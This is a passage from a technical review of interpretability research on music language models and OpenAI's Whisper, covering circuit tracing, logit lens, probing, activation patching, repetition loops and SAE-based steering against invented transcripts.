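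This comparison is more informative than the one with random edges because the same algorithm selected all five groups. Yu and Xia conclude that the models first combine the parts of each chord name, such as the E and the 7, then use the result to predict the next chord.

That first step may have little to do with harmony. Ferrando and Voita found heads in Llama 2 that combine the pieces of a split word and are active across many kinds of text. ChatMusician began as Llama 2 and could use the same heads to combine the pieces of "E7". MuPT learned only from scores, but any model that splits chord names into smaller tokens has to combine them. Edges between chord names are better candidates for a mechanism that handles the progression itself. Those edges had a clear effect in ChatMusician but only a small one in MuPT.

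Results on the Bach chorales also suggest that the written chord names matter more than the notes. Yu and Xia cut the circuit's edges that start from notes in each voice. Cutting the alto's edges had a small effect (0.16). Cutting random edges did more harm than cutting those from the bass (−0.24), which often plays the root of the chord, or those from all four voices together (−0.15), almost 900 per passage. Yu and Xia point out that the chord names already give each root, so MuPT has little need to work it out from the notes. Removing the chord names and having the models predict the final bass note would test whether they can follow harmony from the notes alone.

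### How demanding the random control is

Random edges are a weak control. Auto-Emergence picks strong edges that lead to the prediction, while most random edges are weak and many carry information that never reaches the prediction. ChatMusician's circuit contains only 1.7% of the edges between positions but keeps about a quarter of the total contribution weight, which also includes what each position passes on to itself, so cutting the circuit removes far more information than cutting a random set of the same size. A fairer control would match the random edges to the circuit by strength and layer.

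Even a circuit that beats a stricter control may not be the only one that could explain the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the sequence. The circuits' edges varied with how common the tokens in the prompts were, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits that performed the same computation.

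The result also depends on how the random edges are chosen. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared the damage from removing four published circuits with the damage from removing random circuits of equal size. All four passed this test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but one failed when they came from the whole model. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the effect of removing it.

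A complementary test is to keep the circuit and cut everything else. If the model still predicts the tonic, the circuit is sufficient for the task as well as necessary. Yu and Xia tested only necessity, but *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) showed that the sufficiency test is practical for single inputs. On multiple-choice questions from a standard exam benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of a language model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average.

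Neither test would separate harmony from general reading. That requires comparing the circuit with one for a similar prediction that does not involve a cadence, the move from dominant to tonic. In the indirect-object task, some heads appeared in nearly every route until Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024) also notes that information flow routes tend to include generic components and produce larger circuits than patching does. For music, the comparison could be a passage in which the dominant leads to some other chord. Edges that matter equally in both cases would be used for reading chord names, not for resolving the dominant.

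### A separate circuit for every passage

Yu and Xia traced a new circuit for each of their 963 folk-tune passages. The passages share a pattern in the kinds of edges that matter, but Yu and Xia acknowledge that they did not find a fixed circuit, such as a list of heads, common to all of them. By contrast, in the earlier work on induction heads, researchers can name a head, remove it on any input and predict the result.

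The separate circuits may still fall into a few recurring types. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits for individual prompts in the indirect-object task and found that they formed distinct clusters. The clusters depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in another model, Pythia. Grouping the music circuits this way could show whether the models use one method when the opening tonic is close and another when it is far. Splitting each edge into the contributions of individual heads would then show whether the same heads recur within a group.

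Results may also vary by tune. Nottingham is freely available in ABC notation, so either model may have memorized the endings of some tunes during training. Transposing the passages to new keys would make exact recall less useful without changing the harmonic task.

### From written scores to sound

ChatMusician and MuPT both receive music as text, including chord names. The study therefore shows that a method for tracing information in language models also works when the text describes music. MuPT's results are more useful here because they show that the method can work on a model that wasn't first trained on ordinary language, although the effects are weaker than in ChatMusician.

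Recorded music contains no chord names, so an audio model has to identify the chords from the sound. There is some evidence that audio models do this. Ma, Li and Xia probed MusicGen and MERT, a model that learns representations of recorded music, and found information about pitch and chord roots in the models' activations (*Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, 2024).

Repeating the circuit search on MusicGen would require a new measure of success. ABC notation gives the root of the closing chord in one letter, but the same chord takes many codec tokens, which also depend on the instruments and the recording, so no single logit represents the tonic. Researchers could instead generate the closing chord with and without the circuit and identify it with a chord-recognition program. A team with some of the same members has since started tracing circuits in the song generator YuE2, but for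 musical style, not harmony.

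## Whisper examined with the logit lens, probes and patching

ChatMusician and MuPT process music as text, so Yu and Xia could trace them much like ordinary language models. OpenAI's Whisper takes in sound, which makes some of the same tools harder to apply. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these tools to Whisper large-v3 and to Qwen2-Audio, which passes the output of the same speech encoder to a language model. Most worked with little change. When Whisper gets stuck repeating a phrase, however, the loop seems to depend on how the model attends to the audio, whereas induction heads attend to earlier text.

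### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

Whisper large-v3 has about 1.5 billion parameters, divided between an encoder and a decoder of 32 layers each. The encoder receives 30 seconds of audio at once, padded with silence if the recording is shorter, and turns it into 1,500 vectors. Each position can attend to every other, including later ones. The decoder then writes the transcript token by token. Each decoder layer has an MLP and two attention blocks:

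- **Self-attention** reads the tokens written so far.
- **Cross-attention** reads the encoder's output. It uses the usual attention formula, but the query comes from a text position and the keys and values come from audio positions.

Induction in its usual sense can only occur in the decoder's 640 self-attention heads, 20 in each layer. The encoder does not predict a next item, and it already has access to the sound that follows. Cross-attention attends only to audio, so it cannot look up an earlier token in the transcript.

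In SLAM-ASR, which reuses Whisper's encoder, induction heads attend from the word just written to the audio of the next word. In Whisper, cross-attention heads do this, and they learned it from speech. A Whisper head that attends to the next word in the audio is therefore not evidence that an induction circuit has carried over from text.

### Early studies of Whisper

The idea that induction heads cause Whisper's loops is almost as old as the model. *Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper*, a hackathon project by Rees, Hughes and Reid, examined what happens inside the model when it fails. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates part of their code to November 2022, two months after Whisper's release. An anonymous judge guessed that induction heads "notice and respond to repeated patterns", so that a brief glitch grows into a long repetition, and suggested finding out which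 heads mattered most.

Ellena Reid, one of the team, then studied Whisper tiny, the smallest version of the model, in the LessWrong post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023). Reid played back the clips that most strongly activated individual encoder neurons and found that many neurons responded to a particular speech sound, such as "m" or "l".

Attention in the encoder was mostly local. When Reid let each position attend to only 75 positions (1.5 seconds) on either side, the transcript of a test clip stayed roughly right. With 50 positions it repeated the phrase "what leading", and with 10 it was empty. Reid also replaced half a second of the encoder's output with its output for silence. This removed the words "answer hot questions" from the transcript and left the rest unchanged, so the decoder seems to draw each word from a short stretch of audio.

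The decoder also learned some language from transcripts alone. Given silence and a one-word prompt, it favoured words that often follow the prompt. Reid did not look for induction heads. In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked what induction heads in an audio encoder might be, and nobody in the discussion proposed an answer.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

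To choose a token, a decoder multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix E, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this step to earlier layers:

z(ℓ) = E · r(ℓ),

where r(ℓ) is the normalised residual stream after layer ℓ. The largest entry of z(ℓ) is the token the model would choose if it stopped there. The method needs no training, and it works on Whisper's decoder without changes because the decoder writes text tokens, as a language model does.

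Glazer and colleagues used the logit lens on 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the probability of the eventual token stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates also sounded more like the chosen token. The token after the chosen one began to appear among the top ten candidates at about layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio, but only at about layer 29 in Whisper.

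The encoder has no vocabulary, so the logit lens does not apply to it directly. For the *encoder lens*, Glazer and colleagues took the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and passed them to the decoder to see what text it would produce. They adapted this from a method for studying image generators. The hackathon project had tried to extend the logit lens to Whisper's encoder almost three years earlier.

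On 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, the early layers mostly produced empty transcripts or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that started correctly but then departed from the recording. A recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27 to layer 30, it got stuck in loops on around 60% of the recordings. Only the last two layers gave normal transcripts. Qwen2-Audio instead produced stock phrases. "Kids are talking by the door", probably from a dataset of emotional speech, appeared for 390 of the 400 recordings.

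Whisper's decoder was trained to use the encoder's final layer, so it may produce an empty transcript from layer 10 even if that layer contains information about the words. The lens is therefore better evidence of how the decoder responds to unfamiliar encoder activations, for example by looping, than of what each layer contains. *Behind the Scenes* (2025) adapts the logit lens to read each layer of Whisper's encoder through an emotion classifier. This avoids the decoder, but shows only what each layer contributes to recognising emotion.

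### What linear probes recover

Linear probes needed only a small adjustment. A probe takes one vector per recording, so Glazer and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over time. For the decoder, they used the vector at the token that ends the transcript.

| Property | Part of Whisper | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | Encoder | 25 | 94.6% |
| Clean or difficult recording | Encoder | 27 | 90.0% |
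| One of four English accents | Encoder | 22 | 97.0% |
| Speech or other sound | Decoder | 10–28 | 100% |
| Perfect or poor transcript | Decoder | 22 | 93.4% |

The probe's accuracy on gender was only 55.5% at the input to the encoder, so the later layers make this information easier to read. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time. They concluded that the model's activations hold more information than its answers show. The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled recordings from the same collection.

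*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that loudness and pitch remain easy to predict from Whisper's activations. At layer 31, a linear model explained 96% of the variation in energy and 67% in pitch. Transcription doesn't require either, so being able to predict them from the activations is little evidence that Whisper uses them.

The accent result, 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, is less secure than it looks. The appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, which are hard to reconcile with that figure. The most likely explanation is that the appendix used a different test set, since the main experiment used 337 recordings and the appendix percentages fit 50 recordings for each of the four accents. Glazer and colleagues also do not report keeping the speakers in the training and test sets separate. If the same people appear in both, the probe's accuracy could partly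 reflect differences between voices instead of accents.

For transcript quality, the researchers compared 150 recordings that Whisper transcribed perfectly with the 200 it transcribed worst. They call the poor transcripts hallucinations, a term that usually means fluent text with no basis in the audio. But Whisper makes few mistakes on these audiobook recordings, so many of the 200 probably contain ordinary errors. The set also leaves out recordings with transcripts of intermediate quality, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

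The experiment was also small. Glazer and colleagues describe 400 examples, but their two groups add up to 350, and the accuracies they report are consistent with a total of 300, with 90 held out for testing. With 90 test recordings, the accuracies of 90.0% at layer 10 and 93.4% at layer 22 differ by three transcripts. The result therefore supports a signal somewhere in the middle or late decoder, but not a special role for layer 22. The Whisper probe reached 88.1% on a second collection, Common Voice. For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was 70.2% on audiobooks and 83.6% on Common Voice.

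Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. People had checked 3,611 Whisper transcripts of business conference calls and marked 858 as containing hallucinations. The best linear probes scored a randomly chosen hallucinated transcript above a randomly chosen one without hallucinations 81–82% of the time (the AUC). The probe on the end token did best at layer 14, though results differed little across the middle layers.

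A more complex classifier that used the whole sequence of activations did better. It found two thirds of the hallucinations in the test transcripts, but 42% of its detections were wrong. It did about as well as the best text-based detector, which needed the correct transcript. So probing also works on natural errors, though less well than one would expect from the 93.4% result.

The probe's perfect score for telling speech from other sounds reveals little about what caused Whisper's output. Glazer and colleagues concentrated on non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The model wrote those words even though its decoder contained the information that nobody was speaking.

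### Patching errors caused by context

Speech recognisers sometimes output the word that fits the sentence instead of the one the speaker said. To study this, Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper output the likely word in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

Ordinary activation patching would copy an activation from a run in which the model got the word right. Glazer and colleagues used white noise instead:

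ã = (1 − α) · a(sentence) + α · a(noise),

where a is the output of one component and α sets the strength of the change. The noise contains no correct answer to transplant, so this is closer to damaging a component than to ordinary patching. If damage to a component restores "lice", that component may have been pushing the model toward "rice".

At least one such change restored the spoken word for 136 of Whisper's 153 errors (88.9%). A change in the encoder worked for 130 errors and a change in the decoder for 126. In Qwen2-Audio, 176 of 251 errors were reversible. Glazer and colleagues conclude that expectations from context arise in the encoder as well as the decoder, contrary to the common view that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles language.

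The 136 sentences are those for which at least one intervention worked, after the researchers had tried components throughout the model. No single intervention corrected 88.9% of the errors. The encoder and decoder counts also overlap heavily. If the 136 include every success, at least 120 errors could be corrected by intervening in either the encoder or the decoder, so the experiment does not show where the bias arises.

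A small disturbance anywhere in the model might be enough to flip a close choice between "lice" and "rice". One check would be to apply the same changes to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and count how often they introduce errors. Another would be to choose the best component on half of the 153 sentences and test it on the other half, where it should still work if it actually carries the bias.

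Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to tell apart spoken words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing. Accuracy averaged 85.6% at the encoder's last layer, but words in a category can also sound alike. Country names were the easiest to identify, and many end in "-ia" or "-land". Testing the probes on country names without those endings would show how much they rely on sound.

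### Stopping repetition loops

Whisper sometimes writes the same word or phrase hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues saw this when the speaker repeated a word, switched languages, or was hard to hear. They gathered 102 recordings prone to these loops from the Japanese and English parts of Common Voice. They then changed the output of one block at a time in each of the 32 decoder layers, either setting it to zero or replacing it with that block's output for a clean recording without repetition.

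| Part of the decoder changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention in layer 23 | Stopped 76% of loops |
| Cross-attention in layer 18 | Stopped a further 13% |
| Head 13 of layer 18's cross-attention, alone | Suppressed repetition by 78.1% |
| Self-attention | No measurable effect |
| MLPs | No measurable effect |

This is causal evidence that cross-attention matters to the loops. It is also more specific than the result on context errors, because the researchers intervened on cross-attention, self-attention and the MLPs, and only intervening on cross-attention helped.

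The 78.1% figure for the single head doesn't match any whole number of recordings out of 102, so it may come from a different sample or measure the amount of repetition instead of the number of loops stopped. Glazer and colleagues describe the head as one of 640 in the model, but that is the number of cross-attention heads alone. The decoder also has 640 self-attention heads, and the encoder has 640 more. The researchers appear to have found the head and measured its effect on the same recordings, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the best-performing head.

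They suggest that developers could adjust these components without harming normal transcription, but they don't report error rates for ordinary speech or say whether the repaired transcripts were correct. Replacing cross-attention with activations from another recording could end a loop by making the model write something else, or nothing.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) shows why both invented text and missed speech need to be counted. One fine-tuned version of Whisper rarely wrote text for audio without speech, but it wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which someone actually repeated a word or phrase.

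Zolkepli's tests also limit how far the result could generalise. On 1,440 clips with a known number of repeats, large-v3 rarely wrote too many. The turbo version wrote too many far more often, and the worst 5% of its transcripts had at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio. Turbo has only four decoder layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23. On clips that made large-v3 loop, turbo looped only 17.2% of the time. Even if head 13 controls most loops in large-v3, loops in other versions need a separate explanation.

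Whisper's standard software has a simpler remedy for repetition. Repetitive text compresses unusually well, so the software checks how well each transcript compresses and tries again with more random sampling if it compresses too well. Glazer and colleagues did not test whether changing cross-attention works better than this method.

### Induction heads and loops in language models

Research on text supports the judge's guess from 2022. In a loop, each new copy of the repeated text gives an induction head another match to continue. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links endless repetition to induction heads and to neurons that detect repeated patterns or strengthen copying. It also notes that the probability of the same text rises quickly once repetition begins. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes looping language models in which attention narrows to a short,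 repetitive stretch of recently generated text.

Even in language models, the link between induction heads and repetition is not settled. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the layers that contain repetition-related neurons with those that contain induction heads. The layers matched clearly in Gemma-2B but not in the Pythia or Llama models. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) discusses a rival explanation, that models repeat themselves because their training text does, and leaves open which explanation is correct.

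These accounts concern self-attention, the only kind of attention in a standard language model. Whisper's decoder also has self-attention, but changing it did not stop the loops. Glazer and colleagues propose that cross-attention triggers a loop and self-attention sustains it. In a looping example, the output of layer 18's cross-attention was large at first and then shrank, while its self-attention output stayed large. They suggest that cross-attention stops tracking the current position in the audio, and that changes to self-attention come too late to stop the loop. If so, induction heads could still help sustain the loop, but the size of a block's output does not show what the block is doing.

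Redundancy could also explain the null result. Glazer and colleagues changed self-attention one layer at a time, and Fedorchenko and Alumäe's Llama recogniser kept working even with ten induction heads blocked at once. Disabling self-attention in a single Whisper layer might leave enough other heads to continue the loop.

A third possible explanation is that cross-attention keeps returning to the same stretch of audio, so the decoder transcribes it repeatedly without copying from the transcript. *NPUsper* (2026), which presents a fast version of Whisper for phones, reports that cross-attention in the last layer jumps backward in the recording when the model writes words that nobody said. The software uses these jumps to decide when to stop. The jumps are consistent with this explanation, but they may not cause the errors.

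*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives further evidence that poor audio information contributes to loops. With 30% of the audio masked, loops made up 86% of the words that Whisper-small inserted and 35% of those that large-v3 inserted. The share was under 2% for wav2vec2, which has no decoder that writes text token by token. Qwen3 produced almost no loops even though it also contains a language model, while Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio more heavily, produced many. These results suggest that a decoder that continues its own text makes loops possible and that weak information from the audio makes them more likely.

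### No prefix-matching scores for Whisper's decoder

There are prefix-matching scores for SpiritLM and SLAM-ASR, but searches up to December 2026 found none for Whisper's decoder and no replication of the result for head 13. It is therefore unknown whether Whisper's decoder contains induction heads. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found in *Calm-Whisper* that some of the decoder's self-attention heads contribute to another kind of error, text invented from noise.

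Reid's experiment with silent audio suggests a simple way to take the measurement. Researchers could give the encoder silence and run the usual random-token test on all 640 self-attention heads. They should then repeat the test with real recordings of repeated phrases, because random text over silence is unlike anything in Whisper's training, and a low score on the first test might only mean that the decoder needs speech to work normally.

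If high-scoring heads turned up, the next step would be to disable them together, across all layers, on the 102 looping recordings. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides a model, disabling induction heads and repetition neurons in language models both separately and together. In Whisper, researchers could disable the heads either from the start of the transcript or only after a loop had begun. If Glazer and colleagues are right that self-attention sustains the loop, disabling enough copying heads should end a loop that has already started. If the loops continued unchanged, repeated reading of the same audio would become the more likely cause.

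## Steering Whisper away from invented transcripts

Whisper also writes text for recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop this by changing the encoder's activations while the model runs. By the paper's measure, changing a few sparse autoencoder features cut the rate of invented transcripts from 72.63% to 14.11% in Whisper small and from 86.88% to 27.33% in large-v3. English accuracy fell somewhat, and Chinese transcription became unusable. The measure depends on whether Whisper's built-in filter would let a transcript through, so it is unclear how often the steered model stopped writing text.

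### Text written over noise

For their Calm-Whisper study, Wang and colleagues ran large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, such as air conditioners and street music. The model produced text for 99.97% of them. It wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper on ten clips without speech, and it mostly wrote "you" or "Thank you for watching." OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of uncurated internet audio, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that some of the silence, noise and music in it came with unrelated text.

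Longer inventions can be harmful. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer.

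Whisper's standard software tries to catch such text using two numbers from the decoder: p, the probability of a special "no speech" token, and l, the average log-probability of the generated tokens, which measures the model's confidence. The software discards a segment if p is above 0.6 and l is below −1. OpenAI's original Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), explains that p alone was not reliable enough. The combined test still often fails, because Whisper can invent text when p is low and l is high.

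### What the SAE features respond to

The SAEs come from *AudioSAE*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained one for each encoder layer of several models and studied Whisper small and HuBERT in detail. The training audio totaled about 2,800 hours, roughly 45% music, 40% speech and 15% other sounds. Each SAE for Whisper small learns, without labels, to represent the 768 numbers at one time step as 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active.

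The researchers then looked for features that matched labelled sounds. They found some for laughter, sighs and sneezing in both models, but none that reliably picked out breathing or animal noises. They also used one model to caption the sounds that activated a feature and another to summarise the captions. This method found features for ringing alarms and birdsong. In Whisper's last encoder layer, at least one active feature had the right phoneme label in 92% of frames. That test is lenient, because dozens of features are active at once and only one has to match.

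Most speech properties depend on many features. The researchers had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, before a classifier could no longer recognise the spoken letter "A". It could still recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27%. So the features separate the vowels to some extent, but each vowel depends on many of them.

AudioSAE reports in its abstract that over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds, but it tested this only on HuBERT. It trained a second SAE from a different seed and counted a feature as stable if it was active in mostly the same frames as some feature in the other SAE. On speech, the share of stable features was 7% in layer 1, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. On a collection of everyday sounds, it was only 30% in layer 12. AudioSAE did not run this test on Whisper, so a new SAE might yield a different set of features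 to steer.

### Two ways to steer the encoder

Aparin and colleagues began with about 62,000 clips from collections of noise and sound effects. They labelled a clip as hallucinating if Whisper's transcript passed the filter and as non-hallucinating if the filter would discard it. The first method is contrastive activation addition. At a chosen encoder layer, the steering vector is

v = mean(h | non-hallucinating) − mean(h | hallucinating),

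and the software replaces h with h + αv at every time step. Both groups consist of clips without speech, so v does not point from speech to noise. It points from noise that gets past the filter to noise that the filter catches.

The second method changes SAE features. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the same labels from the features, which gives each feature j a weight βⱼ. They kept the k features with the largest weights in either direction and set sⱼ = −sign(βⱼ) for these and 0 for the rest. A feature that predicts hallucination therefore has s = −1, and one that predicts the opposite has s = +1. They tried two ways of changing the feature strengths z:

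- additive: z′ = z + α · s · z̄, where z̄ is each feature's average strength on a reference dataset;
- multiplicative: z′ = z · αˢ, which divides a feature by α if s = −1 and multiplies it by α if s = +1.

The SAE then turns z′ back into an activation, which replaces the original in the residual stream. The table shows an invented example with four features, using α = 1.5 for the multiplicative method and α = 0.5 for the additive one.

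| Feature | s | Average z̄ | Original z | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicts hallucination | −1 | 4 | 6 | 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| B, predicts the opposite | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C, predicts the opposite but is inactive | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 × 1.5 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| D, not selected | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The additive and multiplicative methods differ when a feature is inactive. Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so only the additive method can switch the feature on. Aparin and colleagues chose the additive method because most features are inactive at any moment.

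They finally changed 25 features in Whisper small with α = 3 and 10 features in large-v3 with α = 5. These are large changes. With α = 3, feature A would go from 6 to −6, although SAE features are normally zero or positive. The researchers do not describe what the selected features respond to, so the SAE gave them a direction that works but not an explanation of why Whisper invents text.

### The results and their cost

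The table shows the main results on about 27,000 test clips without speech. The English columns give WER on the easier ("clean") and harder ("other") parts of LibriSpeech. The last column gives the character error rate (CER) on AISHELL-1, a Mandarin speech dataset. CER works like WER but counts characters instead of words, since written Chinese has no spaces between words.

| Model | Steering | Layers | Hallucination rate | English clean | English other | Mandarin |
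|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | – | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 26.98% |
| Small | Mean difference | 12 | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.95% |
| Small | Mean difference | 6, 9, 12 | 40.60% | 4.98% | 10.76% | 39.67% |
| Small | SAE | 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3 | None | – | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Large-v3 | Mean difference | 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 14.21% |
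| Large-v3 | SAE | 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3 | SAE | 26, 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

SAE steering lowered the hallucination rate much more than adding a mean difference did. In large-v3, it also harmed English transcription less when both methods acted on layer 32 alone. The headline hallucination rate of 27.33% comes from steering two layers, which raised WER on clean English by a relative 75%. Steering only layer 32 gives nearly the same hallucination rate with a much smaller increase in WER, so it looks like the better setting.

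No setting with a large effect would be acceptable for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the SAE, which they say was not trained on Chinese speech. The SAE can't account for all of them, because the mean-difference method doesn't use one and still raised CER on a second Mandarin collection from 22% to 62% when applied to three layers of the small model. The researchers monitored Chinese while choosing their settings, but they computed the steering directions entirely from clips without speech, so nothing in the method protects accuracy in a particular language.

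Part of the effect may also come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Passing large-v3's activations through an SAE without steering lowered the hallucination rate to 78.73% and raised clean English WER to 6.55%, averaged over the layers. Aparin and colleagues do not give the unsteered figures for layer 32 alone, so the share of their best results due to steering is unknown.

The same problem affects the steering experiment in *AudioSAE*. It counted a clip as a false detection of speech if the no-speech probability was below 0.5. Steering 100 features of Whisper small cut the average false-detection rate over three datasets from 0.37 to 0.11, while WER rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. But inserting the SAE without steering had already lowered the rate to about 0.30, about a quarter of the total drop. The team noticed that almost all of the reduction from inserting the SAE came from one dataset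 and left the cause for later study.

### What the hallucination rate counts

Aparin, Popov and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of clips without speech for which

p < 0.6 or l > −1,

that is, for which the filter would keep the segment. Nothing in this formula depends on what the transcript contains. Suppose that Whisper writes "Thank you for watching" over traffic noise with p = 0.55 and l = −0.9. If steering changes these to p = 0.65 and l = −1.1, the clip no longer counts as a hallucination, even if the model writes exactly the same words. The error can also go the other way. A model that confidently writes nothing has a high l, so the formula can count an empty transcript as a hallucination.

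The choice matters more here than in an ordinary evaluation because the filter's decision also supplied the labels for the steering vector and for choosing SAE features, and the researchers used it as the target when tuning α and k. Every step of the method therefore favours moving p and l across their thresholds, which can happen if steering stops the decoder from writing or makes it less confident.

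The hallucination rate can be very misleading on its own. When the researchers steered layer 1 of Whisper small, the rate fell to 0.89%, the lowest they report, but the model could no longer transcribe accurately. Its WER was 124% on clean English speech, and its CER was 751% on one Mandarin collection. Error rates this far above 100% require many inserted words or characters, so the model was still writing plenty of text.

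Steering layer 32 of large-v3 does not break the model in this way. It raised WER on clean English by only 0.27 points, so it affects noise much more than clean English speech. This is good causal evidence that the encoder's output influences how the decoder judges a clip without speech. The result complements that of Wang and colleagues, who reduced invented text by changing the decoder.

Changing the filter's decision is enough to help people who use Whisper's standard software, because they never see discarded segments. But Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, does not offer this filter, so steering would help there only if it changed the text. With the filter on, a shift in p and l could also make the software discard real speech. Aparin and colleagues define a rate for this error but do not report it after steering, and they do not say whether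 the filter was on when they measured WER.

The missing check would take little extra work. Whisper has to write a transcript before anyone can compute l, so Aparin and colleagues must already have had the text. They could count how many transcripts were empty before and after steering, with the filter off, and how many of the rest had changed, but they report no such count. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) uses this simpler definition, in which any text for a clip without speech is a hallucination.

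### Comparison with fine-tuning and filters

Wang and colleagues also counted any text as a hallucination. Disabling self-attention heads 1, 6 and 11 in large-v3's decoder lowered the hallucination rate on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%. They then trained only those three heads in each decoder layer on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. Aparin and colleagues compared these results with their own on the same clips.

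| Method | Hallucination rate, city sounds | English clean | English other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads disabled | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads fine-tuned | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| SAE steering, layer 32 | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
| SAE steering, layers 26 and 32 | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |

Fine-tuning did better in every column, although the first column mixes two measures. Their rates for the unmodified model are close, at 99.97% and 95.98%, but may differ more after steering. If the steered model often writes text that the filter then discards, the gap between steering and fine-tuning is larger than the table shows.

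Fine-tuning can also stop Whisper from transcribing speech. When Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder on noise, it produced almost no text for noise but had a WER of 100% on speech. Zolkepli avoided this by adding training clips in which a synthetic voice says phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced text for 47.8% of 4,421 real clips without speech, down from 99.9%, and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. English WER rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and errors across 58 languages also increased. Testing a steered model on such spoken phrases would show whether it distinguishes noise from speech or just produces less text for both.

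Other remedies don't change the model. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, collected the phrases that Whisper invents most often and deleted them from finished transcripts, which lowered WER. This can also delete real speech, because people do sometimes say "thank you for watching", and Zolkepli found that such lists work well only when one already knows that the clip contains no speech. A voice activity detector, a small program, can instead remove stretches without speech before Whisper receives them, but detectors make mistakes too. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, one common detector classified only 37% of whispered speech as speech, so it would discard much of what a whispering user said.

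Aparin and colleagues compared steering with neither remedy. They also had no random control, such as steering other SAE features by the same amount.

### Steering to correct a recogniser

Most steering experiments are meant to give a model's output a chosen style, and the user can turn the vector off when it isn't wanted. A correction to a speech recogniser has to stay on all the time, because it isn't known in advance which recordings contain speech. Its effect on ordinary speech therefore matters as much as its effect on noise. The correct transcript is usually known, so researchers can score the output without judgements from listeners or another model.

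In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this to reduce errors on accented English by steering Qwen2-Audio's Whisper-style encoder. Their vector is the mean activation for standard English minus the mean for the accent, computed from speakers and sentences that did not appear in the test. They measured success by WER, so their improvements are in the transcript itself.

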